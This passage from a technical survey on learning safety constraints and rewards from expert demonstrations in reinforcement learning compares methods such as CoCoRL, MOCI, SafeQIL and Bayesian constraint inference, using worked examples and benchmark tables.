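Different tasks also don't help if none of them gives the workers a reason to break the rule. If every errand keeps them on the near side of the warehouse, the recordings look the same with or without a rule. A learner that treats unvisited places as forbidden may still mark the forbidden zone correctly, but it will also mark the rest of the far side as forbidden.

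The limits may also differ between experts. Suppose the rule bans forklifts from the zone but allows pedestrians. A learner that infers a single rule obeyed by every expert will discard the ban once the demonstrations include a pedestrian crossing the zone.

### One constraint for many known rewards

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Konwoo Kim, Gokul Swamy and colleagues give the learner the reward of every task. The learner also receives demonstrations of each task and a class of possible constraints, and it infers one constraint for all the tasks. The method has four steps:

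1. Keep only the constraints that every expert satisfies, and pick one of them to start with.
2. For each task, train an agent to maximise that task's reward under the current constraint.
3. Choose a new constraint that gives a high cost to what the agents have done so far and a low cost to what the experts did.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that works best on separate validation data.

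Step 3 adds up the differences over all tasks $k$ and all earlier rounds $j$:

$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{j}\sum_{k}\Big[J_c(\pi_j^k)-J_c(\pi_E^k)\Big]-\Omega(c).$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total constraint cost, $\pi_j^k$ is the agent for task $k$ in round $j$, and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert for that task. The term $\Omega(c)$ stops the constraint from changing too abruptly between rounds. Each agent has its own multiplier, so the method can explain the experts' behavior even when no shared penalty exists.

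With only one task, the learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do in step 3. An agent that acts with some randomness sometimes visits each state it can reach, so the learner can always increase the difference by adding cost to a state that the expert never visited. With several tasks, a visit to a state by any of the experts is evidence against forbidding it.

Recovering the constraint exactly would take the large and varied set of experts described earlier, and Kim and colleagues add that every expert must be at the limit the constraint sets. They consider this impractical, so they also prove a weaker result about new tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. If the learner has seen enough tasks, its agents do almost as well as the experts on average in these new tasks, in both reward and constraint cost. The number of tasks it needs grows with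 the square of the episode length but only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints. Because the result covers only average performance, an agent could still break the constraint badly in a rare task.

They tested the method with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a constraint cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal on the right side of the maze. After one round of constraint learning, the agents matched the experts' reward and violations across all ten tasks. After more rounds, the learned constraint roughly reproduced the walls.

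A network that learned from only one of the tasks placed false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten networks, one on each task, and combined them by taking the average or the maximum of their outputs. Neither combination recovered the maze. The maximum marks a place as forbidden if any one network does, so it keeps all their false walls. Taking the minimum would probably lose real walls, because a network is unlikely to mark a wall that its own task never leads to. Training one network on all the data avoids both problems.

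The maze experiment used simulated experts and gave the learner their ten rewards. Its result is a picture of the learned walls, without an error rate. This is good evidence that varied tasks reduce false prohibitions, but it doesn't show that a learner could also have inferred the rewards.

### Treating mixtures of safe behaviour as safe

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), takes safe demonstrations from several experts but does not use the experts' rewards. For a new task, it also takes that task's reward.

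The method summarises each policy $\pi$ by a list of expected feature totals, $\mathbf f(\pi)$, such as the time spent speeding. It assumes that every true constraint cost is a weighted sum of these features, so that $J_i(\pi)=\phi_i^{\top}\mathbf f(\pi)$ for some unknown weights $\phi_i$. Suppose policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfy the limit $J_i\le\epsilon_i$. An agent that follows $\pi_1$ in a share $\lambda$ of its episodes and $\pi_2$ in the rest then has a constraint cost of

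$$\lambda J_i(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_i(\pi_2)\;\le\;\lambda\epsilon_i+(1-\lambda)\epsilon_i=\epsilon_i .$$

For example, one driver speeds 18% of the time and follows too closely 4% of the time, while another speeds 2% of the time and follows too closely 16% of the time. An equal mixture of the two does each 10% of the time. If both drivers are within the limits, so is the mixture, and the learner can conclude this without knowing the limits.

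The same reasoning works for any number of experts. All their mixtures form the convex hull of their feature totals. CoCoRL turns the flat faces of this hull into the limits of a new CMDP, and a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy for the new reward.

Menner and colleagues drew their hull around recorded states, so it couldn't exclude an obstacle in the middle of a room. Mixing whole policies avoids this problem. An agent that passes an obstacle on the left in half its episodes and on the right in the other half never hits it. But the features must be detailed enough. If the only feature is average sideways position, driving straight into the obstacle looks the same as the mixture.

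This argument doesn't require the experts to be optimal. It also doesn't matter whether a driver keeps to the speed limit because of the law or because of nerves, since the driving is safe either way. But to guarantee safety, CoCoRL forbids everything outside the hull, including safe behavior that the experts merely didn't care to do. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without more assumptions, because the true limits could coincide with the hull.

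With enough varied experts, the hull contains the best permitted policy for a new task. The proof assumes that the experts are optimal, that all rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that new rewards come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. If the true safe set has ten corners, the bound requires about 1,060 experts to keep the probability of missing the best policy to at most 5%. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

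With similar assumptions, the learner can also prove that some policies are forbidden. Suppose the only feature is average speed. One expert averages 2 and another 5, and each strictly prefers their own speed to the other's. If rewards are linear in speed, the expert at 5 must prefer 7 even more, so a constraint must forbid 7. But if that expert actually prefers 5 to every other speed, no linear reward can represent the preference, and the learner again mistakes it for a prohibition.

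### CoCoRL on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL, each of which adds something learned from the experts to the new task's reward:

- **Average IRL** infers a separate reward for each expert and adds their average.
- **Shared Reward IRL** infers a personal reward for each expert and a penalty common to all of them, and adds the penalty.
- **Known Reward IRL** receives the experts' true rewards, infers only the common penalty, and adds it.

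The first tests used 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, even when the goals or the reliability of the agent's moves changed. The IRL versions often broke the limits in the original task and did so more often after transfer. In a supplementary comparison on the original task, Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL did become safe after enough demonstrations, but their policies were then far from the best. Known Reward IRL earned a high reward but stayed unsafe, so a fixed penalty did not enforce the limits even when the true rewards were known.

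The second set of tests used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. The constraints allowed speeding in at most 20% of steps, following too closely in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and colliding in 5%. "Safe" here means within those limits, so some collisions are allowed. The demonstrations came from computer-generated drivers, each optimised for its own destination and preferences. In one transfer test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to go straight on. In the other, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones.

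CoCoRL stayed within the limits in all settings over five seeds, and its policies earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the hull, so the car used a default controller that kept it still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. IRL's policies drove reasonably well and usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but they often broke the speed and distance limits. They broke them much more often when the reward changed, probably because the penalty was then the wrong size.

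The success in going straight depended on which features the researchers used for constraint learning. The simulator has nine features, including one that records going straight. The researchers used only the four that appear in the true constraints, which measure speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. This in effect told the learner in advance that direction was a matter of preference. If the learner had also used the feature for going straight, its hull would have contained no policy that went straight, because none of the experts did. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all nine features but then needs more, and more varied, demonstrations.

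Kim and colleagues criticise the approach because a learner that can only replay mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. They are partly right. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features and the dynamics haven't changed, the best mixture is one of the demonstrated policies. An idealised imitation method that picked the best demonstrated policy did exactly as well as CoCoRL in those grid tests. But when the dynamics changed, the imitation method became unsafe because it reused the old policy. CoCoRL stayed safe because it kept the limits on feature totals and found a new policy that satisfied them.

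### Splitting a reward into a task part and a remainder

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer both the reward and the constraint from demonstrations of one task. Their method, the transferable constraint learning mentioned earlier, infers a total reward and treats the part that the designer's list of task features can't explain as the constraint. The learner picks the task reward that uses only those features and whose policy comes closest to the policy for the total reward. It doesn't compare tasks to find out what they share, because other tasks appear only later, when an agent reuses the constraint.

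In a new task, the agent maximises the new reward while keeping the constraint cost at or below its highest value at any demonstrated step. This rule turns the learned penalty back into a limit with a new multiplier, much as Hugessen and colleagues later recommended. The bound comes from the demonstrations, so nobody has to supply a budget. But one careless step by the expert can loosen the limit for every future task.

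One simulated task was to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object more than 15 degrees. The list of task features contained only the positions of the tray and the goal. The task reward therefore couldn't explain why the expert kept the object upright, so the learner had to attribute that to the constraint. This division was correct because Jang and colleagues had designed the constraint and knew what to leave out of the list.

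The learner received 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The tests used 6,000 simulated situations with three kinds of object. Half the situations had starts and goals similar to the demonstrated ones, and half had random ones. The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With new objects, it beat the next-best method by up to 72%, although the paper doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points. Four of the five competing methods did worse even though they were given a task reward to start from. In two further simulated tasks, following a wall at a fixed distance and wiping a curved surface with enough force, the method had the lowest violation rate.

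Jang and colleagues also tested directly whether their method separated the constraint from the task reward, using 100 simulated tasks in which an agent had to reach a point on a plane. The constraint their method learned was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the constraints learned by the other methods correlated strongly with it. The other methods had apparently learned parts of the task as constraints, which would explain why those constraints interfered with new tasks.

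The robot trials used a Panda arm, the same model that Chaubey and colleagues used. In the tray-carrying trial, the learner received 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then had to carry a T-shaped one. The demonstrations came from a policy that the researchers had trained on the robot for six hours with the true constraint. Learning and reusing the constraint took another two hours on the robot, where a motor pulled the object upright after each failure. The arm carried both objects without tilting them far. In the other trial, the learner acquired the constraint and the new policy in simulation, and the real arm then moved a ball along a new curved wall without dropping it or touching the wall.

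Jang and colleagues describe both trials as successful but don't report how many attempts the robot made or how many failed. The trials show that a constraint learned this way can work on real hardware with a new object or wall, but not how often it does or whether it would work with demonstrations from people, whose habits the designer's list may not cover.

### Sorting experts without labels

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), the method that Shah and colleagues published in May 2026, infers the reward weights of several types of expert and the states that none of them may enter. The learner knows the dynamics, the features and the number of types, but not which expert produced which trajectory. It repeats three steps:

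1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert, given the current rewards and constraints.
2. Update the reward weights of each type by maximum-entropy IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Consider the states that no expert visited. Forbid the one that most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations together, and continue until the increase falls below a threshold.

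The last step extends Scobee and Sastry's greedy search to several rewards. The search can still mark a state as forbidden when one type of expert would avoid it anyway, provided another type would have had a good reason to enter it.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the learned constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027. Two methods designed for a single known reward had errors of 0.25 (a greedy likelihood method) and 0.36 (the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues). If each cell counts as either forbidden or permitted, an error of 0.027 is equivalent to getting about two thirds of a cell wrong out of 25, and the other two errors are equivalent to getting about six and nine cells wrong. Shah and colleagues don't report the spread of these results or say which reward they supplied to the other two methods, which can't represent two types of expert.

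Another of their experiments suggests that the advantage doesn't come from separating the experts. They ran their method on mixed demonstrations from two types of expert, once assuming two types and once assuming only one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 50 random seeds.

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |
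| Share of marked states truly forbidden | 0.857 ± 0.176 | 0.869 ± 0.157 |
| Share of forbidden states found | 0.935 ± 0.141 | 0.955 ± 0.109 |
| Share of permitted states marked as forbidden | 0.0219 ± 0.0270 | 0.0206 ± 0.0257 |

The version with two types did better on every measure, but by much less than the spread between seeds. Both versions used the same demonstrations for each seed, so a paired comparison might reveal a small, consistent gain. Shah and colleagues claim statistical significance only for the improvement in likelihood. The version with one type also had about the same error as the main result, which was 0.027. Most of the improvement over the other methods therefore seems to come from something other than the second type, perhaps from learning a reward at all.

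### A threshold between dislike and prohibition

The method's threshold causes its false prohibitions, such as those on the permitted cells that neither the grass-loving nor the rock-loving expert had visited. Shah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 in the 50-seed comparison. By the earlier likelihood formula, the learner then forbids any unvisited state that it would expect to see in more than about 5% of trajectories, at least if all experts have the same reward.

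Suppose the experts dislike a permitted cell and enter it on only 6% of their trips. The probability that 20 demonstrations all miss it is $0.94^{20}\approx 29\%$. If they all miss it and the learner has estimated the 6% correctly, the learner forbids the cell. With 100 demonstrations, the probability of a miss falls to about 0.2%. This fits the experiments, in which false prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations and slightly more common when the grid grew but the number of demonstrations stayed at 20.

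A higher threshold prevents more of these mistakes, and the highest one tested, 2.0, gave the fewest false prohibitions. But a threshold of 2.0 raises the 5% to about 86%, so the learner would recognise a wall only if nearly every expert would otherwise have walked through it. The comparison of thresholds counts only false prohibitions, so it doesn't show how many real ones the learner missed at 2.0.

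The learner can also record one prohibition twice. In the experiment with grass and rocks, it marked the water cells as forbidden and gave water a negative weight in both experts' rewards. This probably happened because of the order of the steps. Before the learner has forbidden any water cells, its model predicts that experts will sometimes enter them. The experts never do, so the IRL step lowers the weight of water. Once all the water cells are forbidden, the model predicts no visits, and nothing in the data would raise the weight again.

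Shah and colleagues count the negative weights as correct because the experts avoid water. But the experts could never enter water, so they would have behaved the same way whether they hated it or loved it. If a new task uses a waterproof robot and somebody deletes the prohibition, the negative weights will still keep the robot away from water. On a new map, the prohibitions no longer apply because they are a list of cells on the old map. Only the negative weights carry over, so the robot will cross water for a large enough reward.

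### When the experts also share a body

Experts who drive the same kind of vehicle have the same braking limits as well as the same rules. Qadri and colleagues found that constraint learning doesn't separate the two. It recovers the backward reachable tube described earlier, so for the lorry that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, the learned constraint looks like a rule against being less than 40 metres from the wall at that speed.

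The tube can also depend on disturbances, and *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) defines it for the worst possible ones over a given period. If rain could halve the lorry's braking, the stopping distance would grow from 40 to 80 metres, even though the wall and the rules are the same.

This result is useful for another lorry with the same brakes, which can stay safe by never entering the tube. If it knew only where the wall was, it would also have to plan far enough ahead to stop in time. But the same constraint is too strict for a robot that can stop sooner and too loose for one that needs longer, as the earlier comparison of the lorry and the car showed.

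Adding tasks with different rewards doesn't solve this, because the tube doesn't depend on the reward. Two lorries with different destinations but the same brakes have to stay out of the same states. Slow tasks do help locate the wall. A lorry parking at 2 metres per second needs only 0.4 metres to stop, so it can show that most of the space near the wall is permitted at low speed. The learner must then express the constraint in terms of both speed and position, because position alone can't distinguish parking from driving past.

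CoCoRL avoids part of the problem in the driving test because its features measure collisions and departures from the road directly, so the learner doesn't have to infer which situations make a crash inevitable. When the other drivers become aggressive, the optimiser searches for a policy that keeps the crash rate within the old limit. This only works if somebody has already identified the failures and can measure them.

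Different rules can lead to the same tube, so a learner that knows the lorry's brakes might still fail to transfer the constraint by removing their effect and adding that of the new vehicle's brakes. Suppose there is also a speed limit of 18 metres per second over the last 30 metres before the wall. A lorry can't safely exceed about 17.3 metres per second there anyway, so its recordings don't reveal the speed limit. A car with brakes twice as strong could enter that stretch at 24 metres per second and still stop before the wall. If the learner transfers only the wall, the car will break the speed limit. Only recordings of vehicles with stronger brakes could have revealed that limit.

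## How well the recovered constraints and rewards hold up in tests

Researchers usually test a constraint learner by running an agent in the demonstrated task and watching how it behaves. This test would not reveal whether a learner had missed the lorry's hidden speed limit, because the lorry has to drive below that limit anyway. Researchers must compare the inferred reward and constraint with the true ones, or use them in a new task, to find out whether they are right.

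### What each score measures

Suppose the marked zone consists of 10 floor cells and really is off limits. As before, crossing it earns −4 and going round it earns −6. Three learners watch the robot go round and infer different explanations:

- **Correct pair.** The learner infers the true reward and forbids exactly the 10 cells.
- **Constraint too large.** The learner infers the true reward but forbids 30 cells, including 20 permitted ones that the robot never used.
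- **Penalty only.** The learner infers a penalty of 3 for crossing and no constraint.

The new floor in the table has only one detour, which earns −10 and runs through the 20 wrongly forbidden cells. *Return* is the total true task reward the robot collects.

| Score | Correct pair | Constraint too large | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route on the demonstrated floor | same as expert | same as expert | same as expert |
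| Violations there | none | none | none |
| Return there | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Overlap with the true constraint | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Error in the reward for crossing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Violations on the new floor | none | none | every trip |
| Return on the new floor | −10 | never arrives | −4 |

All three learners do equally well on the demonstrated floor, although two of them are wrong.

Matching the expert's behavior is a particularly weak test. Liu and colleagues describe ICRL as continuing until the agent reproduces the demonstrations, so a close match mainly shows that training has finished.

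Return can be misleading too. On the new floor, the robot with the penalty has the highest return because it crosses the forbidden zone. Researchers therefore often count only reward that the agent earned legally, but they can do this in more than one way. An agent that earns 900, breaks the rule and then earns another 100 has a legal reward of 900 if we stop counting at the violation, but the episode adds nothing if we count only episodes without violations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes its reward score in both ways.

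A violation rate also has to fit the type of constraint. The agent in the energy example satisfies a soft limit of 3 units even though it exceeds 3 in half its episodes. Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, studies a stricter type, the *probabilistic constraint*, which limits how often an episode's total may exceed a threshold. The same agent would fail a probabilistic constraint that allowed totals above 3 in at most 20% of episodes. Gaurav assumes a known reward and reports the recovered constraint separately from the behaviour it produces.

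Shaping makes a learned reward harder to score. In the dock example, a direct comparison would count the shaped reward as a large error, although it leads to the same route. Researchers can instead give the learned reward to an agent in changed conditions and measure how much true reward the agent loses, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did in their grid.

### A benchmark with known constraints

Before 2022, most research groups tested constraint learning on their own tasks. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a common set of tasks, which later studies have reused. In these tasks, the learners receive the true reward and infer only the constraint.

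The researchers added every constraint themselves. Nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers obey, so nobody could check a constraint learned from their driving. To produce the demonstrations, the researchers trained an agent that knew the constraint and discarded every run in which it broke the rule. There are three groups of tasks:

- **Grids.** Four 7-by-7 grids have different sets of forbidden cells.
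- **Robots.** Five simulated MuJoCo robots, including HalfCheetah, must not go too far in one direction.
- **Highway.** A simulated car drives among traffic from recordings of German motorways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. It must either stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

In the robot and highway tasks, the researchers chose active constraints, meaning limits that an agent would break if it didn't know them. They rejected stricter highway limits. With a speed limit of 35 metres per second, the car was already speeding at the start of many scenarios. With a minimum distance of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that knew the rule often left the road to make room.

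They compared four methods. GACL adds the logarithm of a learned safety rating to the reward, so the rating acts as a penalty. BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses the classifier as a constraint. MECL is the maximum-entropy method from Malik, Anwar and colleagues' *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. VICRL, introduced with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, followed by the average legal reward.

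| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%; 3,478 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,025 | 0%; 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,214 | 0%; 11,956 | 0%; 8,546 | 2%; 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 142 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14%; −19 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
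| Highway, distance | 19%; −17 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

No method was best on every task. VICRL earned the most legal reward in four tasks but still broke the rule in 24% to 59% of runs on the pendulum, swimmer and highway tasks. GACL had the fewest violations on the highway but by far the lowest reward, and it drove off the road much more often than the other methods. The other three methods' highway rewards had standard deviations above 10, so the small differences between them mean little.

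The pendulum task, in which a cart balances a pole, is hard because the highest reward lies next to the position limit. The cart earns 0.1 per step to the right of the centre and 1 per step to the left of −0.01, but it must not go left of −0.015. To earn the full reward without breaking the limit, it has to stay in a strip 0.005 wide. GACL, the method with penalties, broke the limit in every run.

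### Noise, flawed demonstrations and a second rule

The benchmark also included demonstrations that broke the rule. The researchers made the expert take some random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its trajectories contained a violation. The learners' own violations rose and their legal rewards fell, especially for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%.

Another test added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods were fairly robust until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, because they learned stricter constraints. This may not be a real improvement, since the violation rate doesn't show whether the extra prohibitions were correct.

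When the highway experts had to obey both the speed and the distance limit, the violation rates hardly changed but the learners earned much less reward. The extra constraint could explain part of this drop, since it rules out some rewarding behaviour.

### Matching the expert with the wrong constraint

In the robot and highway tests, the researchers judged a constraint by the behaviour of an agent that used it. In the grids, they could also compare the learned constraints directly with the forbidden cells.

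BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but their constraints differed considerably from the true ones. In most settings, the learned constraints forbade too many cells. MECL and VICRL include a term that discourages large constraints, but it had little effect.

Even in small grids with the true reward, matching behaviour came with incorrect constraints, which is strong evidence that matching behaviour doesn't establish a correct constraint. The benchmark shows the constraints as pictures without overlap scores, so the size of the error is unclear. A similar check is much harder for the robots, whose states have up to 113 dimensions.

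Flaws in the demonstrations may explain some of the errors. In the easier robot tasks, some learners outperformed the method that had trained the experts, even though the experts knew the constraints. Those experts were therefore probably not optimal, and a learner that assumes they were can conclude that a better action is forbidden when the experts only failed to find it.

Several later studies have evaluated more than the learner's behaviour. Yue and colleagues tested transfer in 2025, and the 2026 study of Counterfactual KKT measured the overlap between learned and true forbidden areas. Both studies gave the learner the reward. Shah and colleagues also measured constraint error in 2026, but their learner had to infer the rewards of two experts.

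### SafeQIL and human demonstrations

In MECL, a trajectory's safety rating is the product of the ratings of all its steps, so a trajectory of 500 steps each rated 0.99 is rated only 0.007. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026) argues that this can make an agent too cautious, and introduces SafeQIL, which evaluates the safety of each state separately.

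SafeQIL receives the task reward but not the constraint cost. It trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The agent learns mainly from the task reward in familiar states and mainly from a negative safety reward, the logarithm of the network's estimate, in unfamiliar ones. A further loss lowers the value of an action in an unfamiliar state if that value exceeds the value of a comparable demonstrated action. The agent can still learn that some actions lead back to familiar states.

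This method treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. It combines safety and reward in a single value, so it doesn't produce a separate constraint that researchers could compare with the true one or apply to a task with a different reward.

The tests used four navigation and pushing tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. People provided 40 demonstrations of each task using a keyboard. The table gives average reward and then average safety cost per episode, over three random seeds. "Imitation" is SAC-GAIL, which learns from the demonstrations without using the task reward.

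| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | Agent without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.4; 0 | 5.3; 34 | 21.9; 63 | 7.2; 45 | 27.5; 49 |
| Circle | 24.3; 0 | 27.1; 29 | 26.3; 5 | 11.9; 34 | 58.8; 392 |
| Button | 14.1; 0 | −3.8; 70 | −14.1; 35 | 0.1; 98 | 19.5; 299 |
| Push | 7.5; 0 | −0.6; 57 | −9.1; 56 | 0.8; 88 | 1.5; 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety. VICRL's average cost in the Goal task was higher than that agent's. None of the learners came close to the human demonstrators, who never broke a rule. SafeQIL's average reward was negative in the Button and Push tasks, and its cost in the Button task varied widely, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

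The Push results also show that a low reward isn't always caused by a bad constraint. Even the agent without constraints earned only 1.5, while people earned 7.5 without breaking any rules. The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm apparently couldn't do the task well, so we can't tell how much reward the other agents lost by being too cautious.

Another test on the Goal task removed the loss that limits values in unfamiliar states. The average cost fell from 34 to 29, but its standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. The loss may make results more consistent without making the agent safer on average, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

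### Stating uncertainty about the constraint

A learner that returns only one constraint doesn't tell the user how strongly the data supports it. Bayesian methods instead calculate a *posterior*, the probability of each possible constraint $c$ given the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(c\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid c)\,P(c).$$

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the constraint before the learner sees any data. In the three-path example, suppose the learner knows that all paths earn the same reward and starts with a 50% probability that path A is banned. One demonstration that avoids A raises this to 60%, and ten raise it to 98.3%.

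Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) apply this idea in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called BICRL. It can learn from partial trajectories, or even from separate state-action pairs, and it allows for imperfect experts and random outcomes. The posterior can also help choose which demonstration to request next, or plan a policy that stays safe under several plausible constraints. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than with earlier methods.

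*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses preferences between demonstrations to infer constraints. VICRL extends the Bayesian approach to continuous robot tasks by learning a distribution over how permissible each action is.

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods often average the posterior into a single constraint, which hides the uncertainty. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level $\lambda$ and should then return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$.

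They explain the method by imagining that people judge whether a trajectory $\tau$ is safe. The share who would call it safe is $\phi(\tau)$. The learner represents its uncertainty about this share by a *beta distribution*, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. It then uses a cautious estimate $\phi^*(\tau)$ that satisfies

$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)=\lambda .$$

A neural network compares the trajectory with every demonstration and adds up the evidence, like counting votes for "safe" and "unsafe". If we start by treating every possible share of "safe" votes as equally likely, four votes for "safe" and none for "unsafe" give a cautious estimate of that share of $0.1^{1/5}\approx0.63$ at 90% confidence. With 49 votes for "safe", the estimate rises to $0.1^{1/50}\approx0.95$. More evidence therefore lets the learner permit more at the same confidence level.

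The user can also set a minimum reward. If the agent can't earn it under the inferred constraint, the user needs more demonstrations or has to accept a lower confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues tested the Walker robot at 80% confidence with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. When they used 150 demonstrations and raised the confidence level from 30% to 90%, the agent violated the constraint less often but also earned less reward.

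They also tested all five robots with a confidence level of 70%. The violation rate was below 30% for every robot except the pendulum. We would expect this if the confidence level is accurate and the agent obeys the learned constraint. But a violation rate below 30% doesn't prove that the constraint is strict enough with 70% probability, because an agent may have no reason to enter a dangerous area that the learner wrongly permits.

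A separate test checked the predicted probabilities of safety on 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories for each robot. Among trajectories given an 80% probability of being safe, about 80% should be safe. The method's predictions were closer to this ideal than VICRL's for four robots and about equally close for the pendulum.

### Uncertainty about the reward

Neither approach covers uncertainty about the expert's task reward. Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a posterior only over constraints. Subramanian and colleagues give the learner the reward and leave learning rewards and constraints together to future work.

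Ignoring this uncertainty can make a learner far too confident. Suppose path A is legal but the expert dislikes it, as if it carried a penalty of 3. The expert then takes A on only 2.4% of trips, so there is a 78% chance that ten demonstrations all avoid it. If they do, a learner that wrongly assumes the paths have equal rewards becomes 98.3% certain that A is banned.

Now suppose the learner also includes the penalty as a possible explanation, and starts with equal probabilities for a ban, a penalty of 3 and no reason to avoid A. After the same ten demonstrations, the probabilities are about 56% for a ban, 43% for a penalty and 1% for neither. The demonstrations still show that something keeps the expert away from A, but they are not enough to conclude that it is a ban.

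A confidence level wouldn't reveal this mistake, because a false ban is stricter than the true constraint and so meets the requirement. More demonstrations would help only after the expert took path A, which might not happen for tens of thousands of trips if the penalty were 10.

The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues allows for some uncertainty about the task cost, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the remaining explanations.

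### Tests of joint learners

The table covers experiments in which the learner had to infer both the reward and the constraint. Menner and colleagues, Liu and Zhu, and Chaubey and colleagues compared the inferred rewards and constraints with the true ones, but only for computer-generated demonstrations. Park and colleagues and Jang and colleagues measured success in new situations but not the error in the learned reward. None of the studies measured constraint recovery, reward recovery and success in new situations together.

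Jang and colleagues checked whether the learned constraint was correlated with the true task reward. This tests whether the method separated the constraint from the reward, but not whether the constraint was correct. Shah and colleagues checked whether the learned reward weights had plausible signs. A dash means no known score.

| Study | Dynamics known | Demonstrations | Tested on | Constraint scored | Reward scored | Transfer scored |
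|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menner and colleagues (2018) | yes | synthetic and human | simulation and recorded human movements | synthetic only | synthetic only | — |
| Park and colleagues (2020) | yes | simulated | simulation and hardware | — | — | yes |
| Chou and colleagues (2020) | yes | synthetic | simulation | yes | — | — |
| Liu and Zhu (2022) | yes | synthetic and human | simulation | yes | synthetic only | — |
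| Jang and colleagues (2023) | no | synthetic | simulation and hardware | indirectly | — | yes |
| Chaubey and colleagues (2024) | yes | synthetic and human | simulation and hardware | synthetic only | synthetic only | — |
| Shah and colleagues (2026) | yes | synthetic | simulation | yes | signs only | — |
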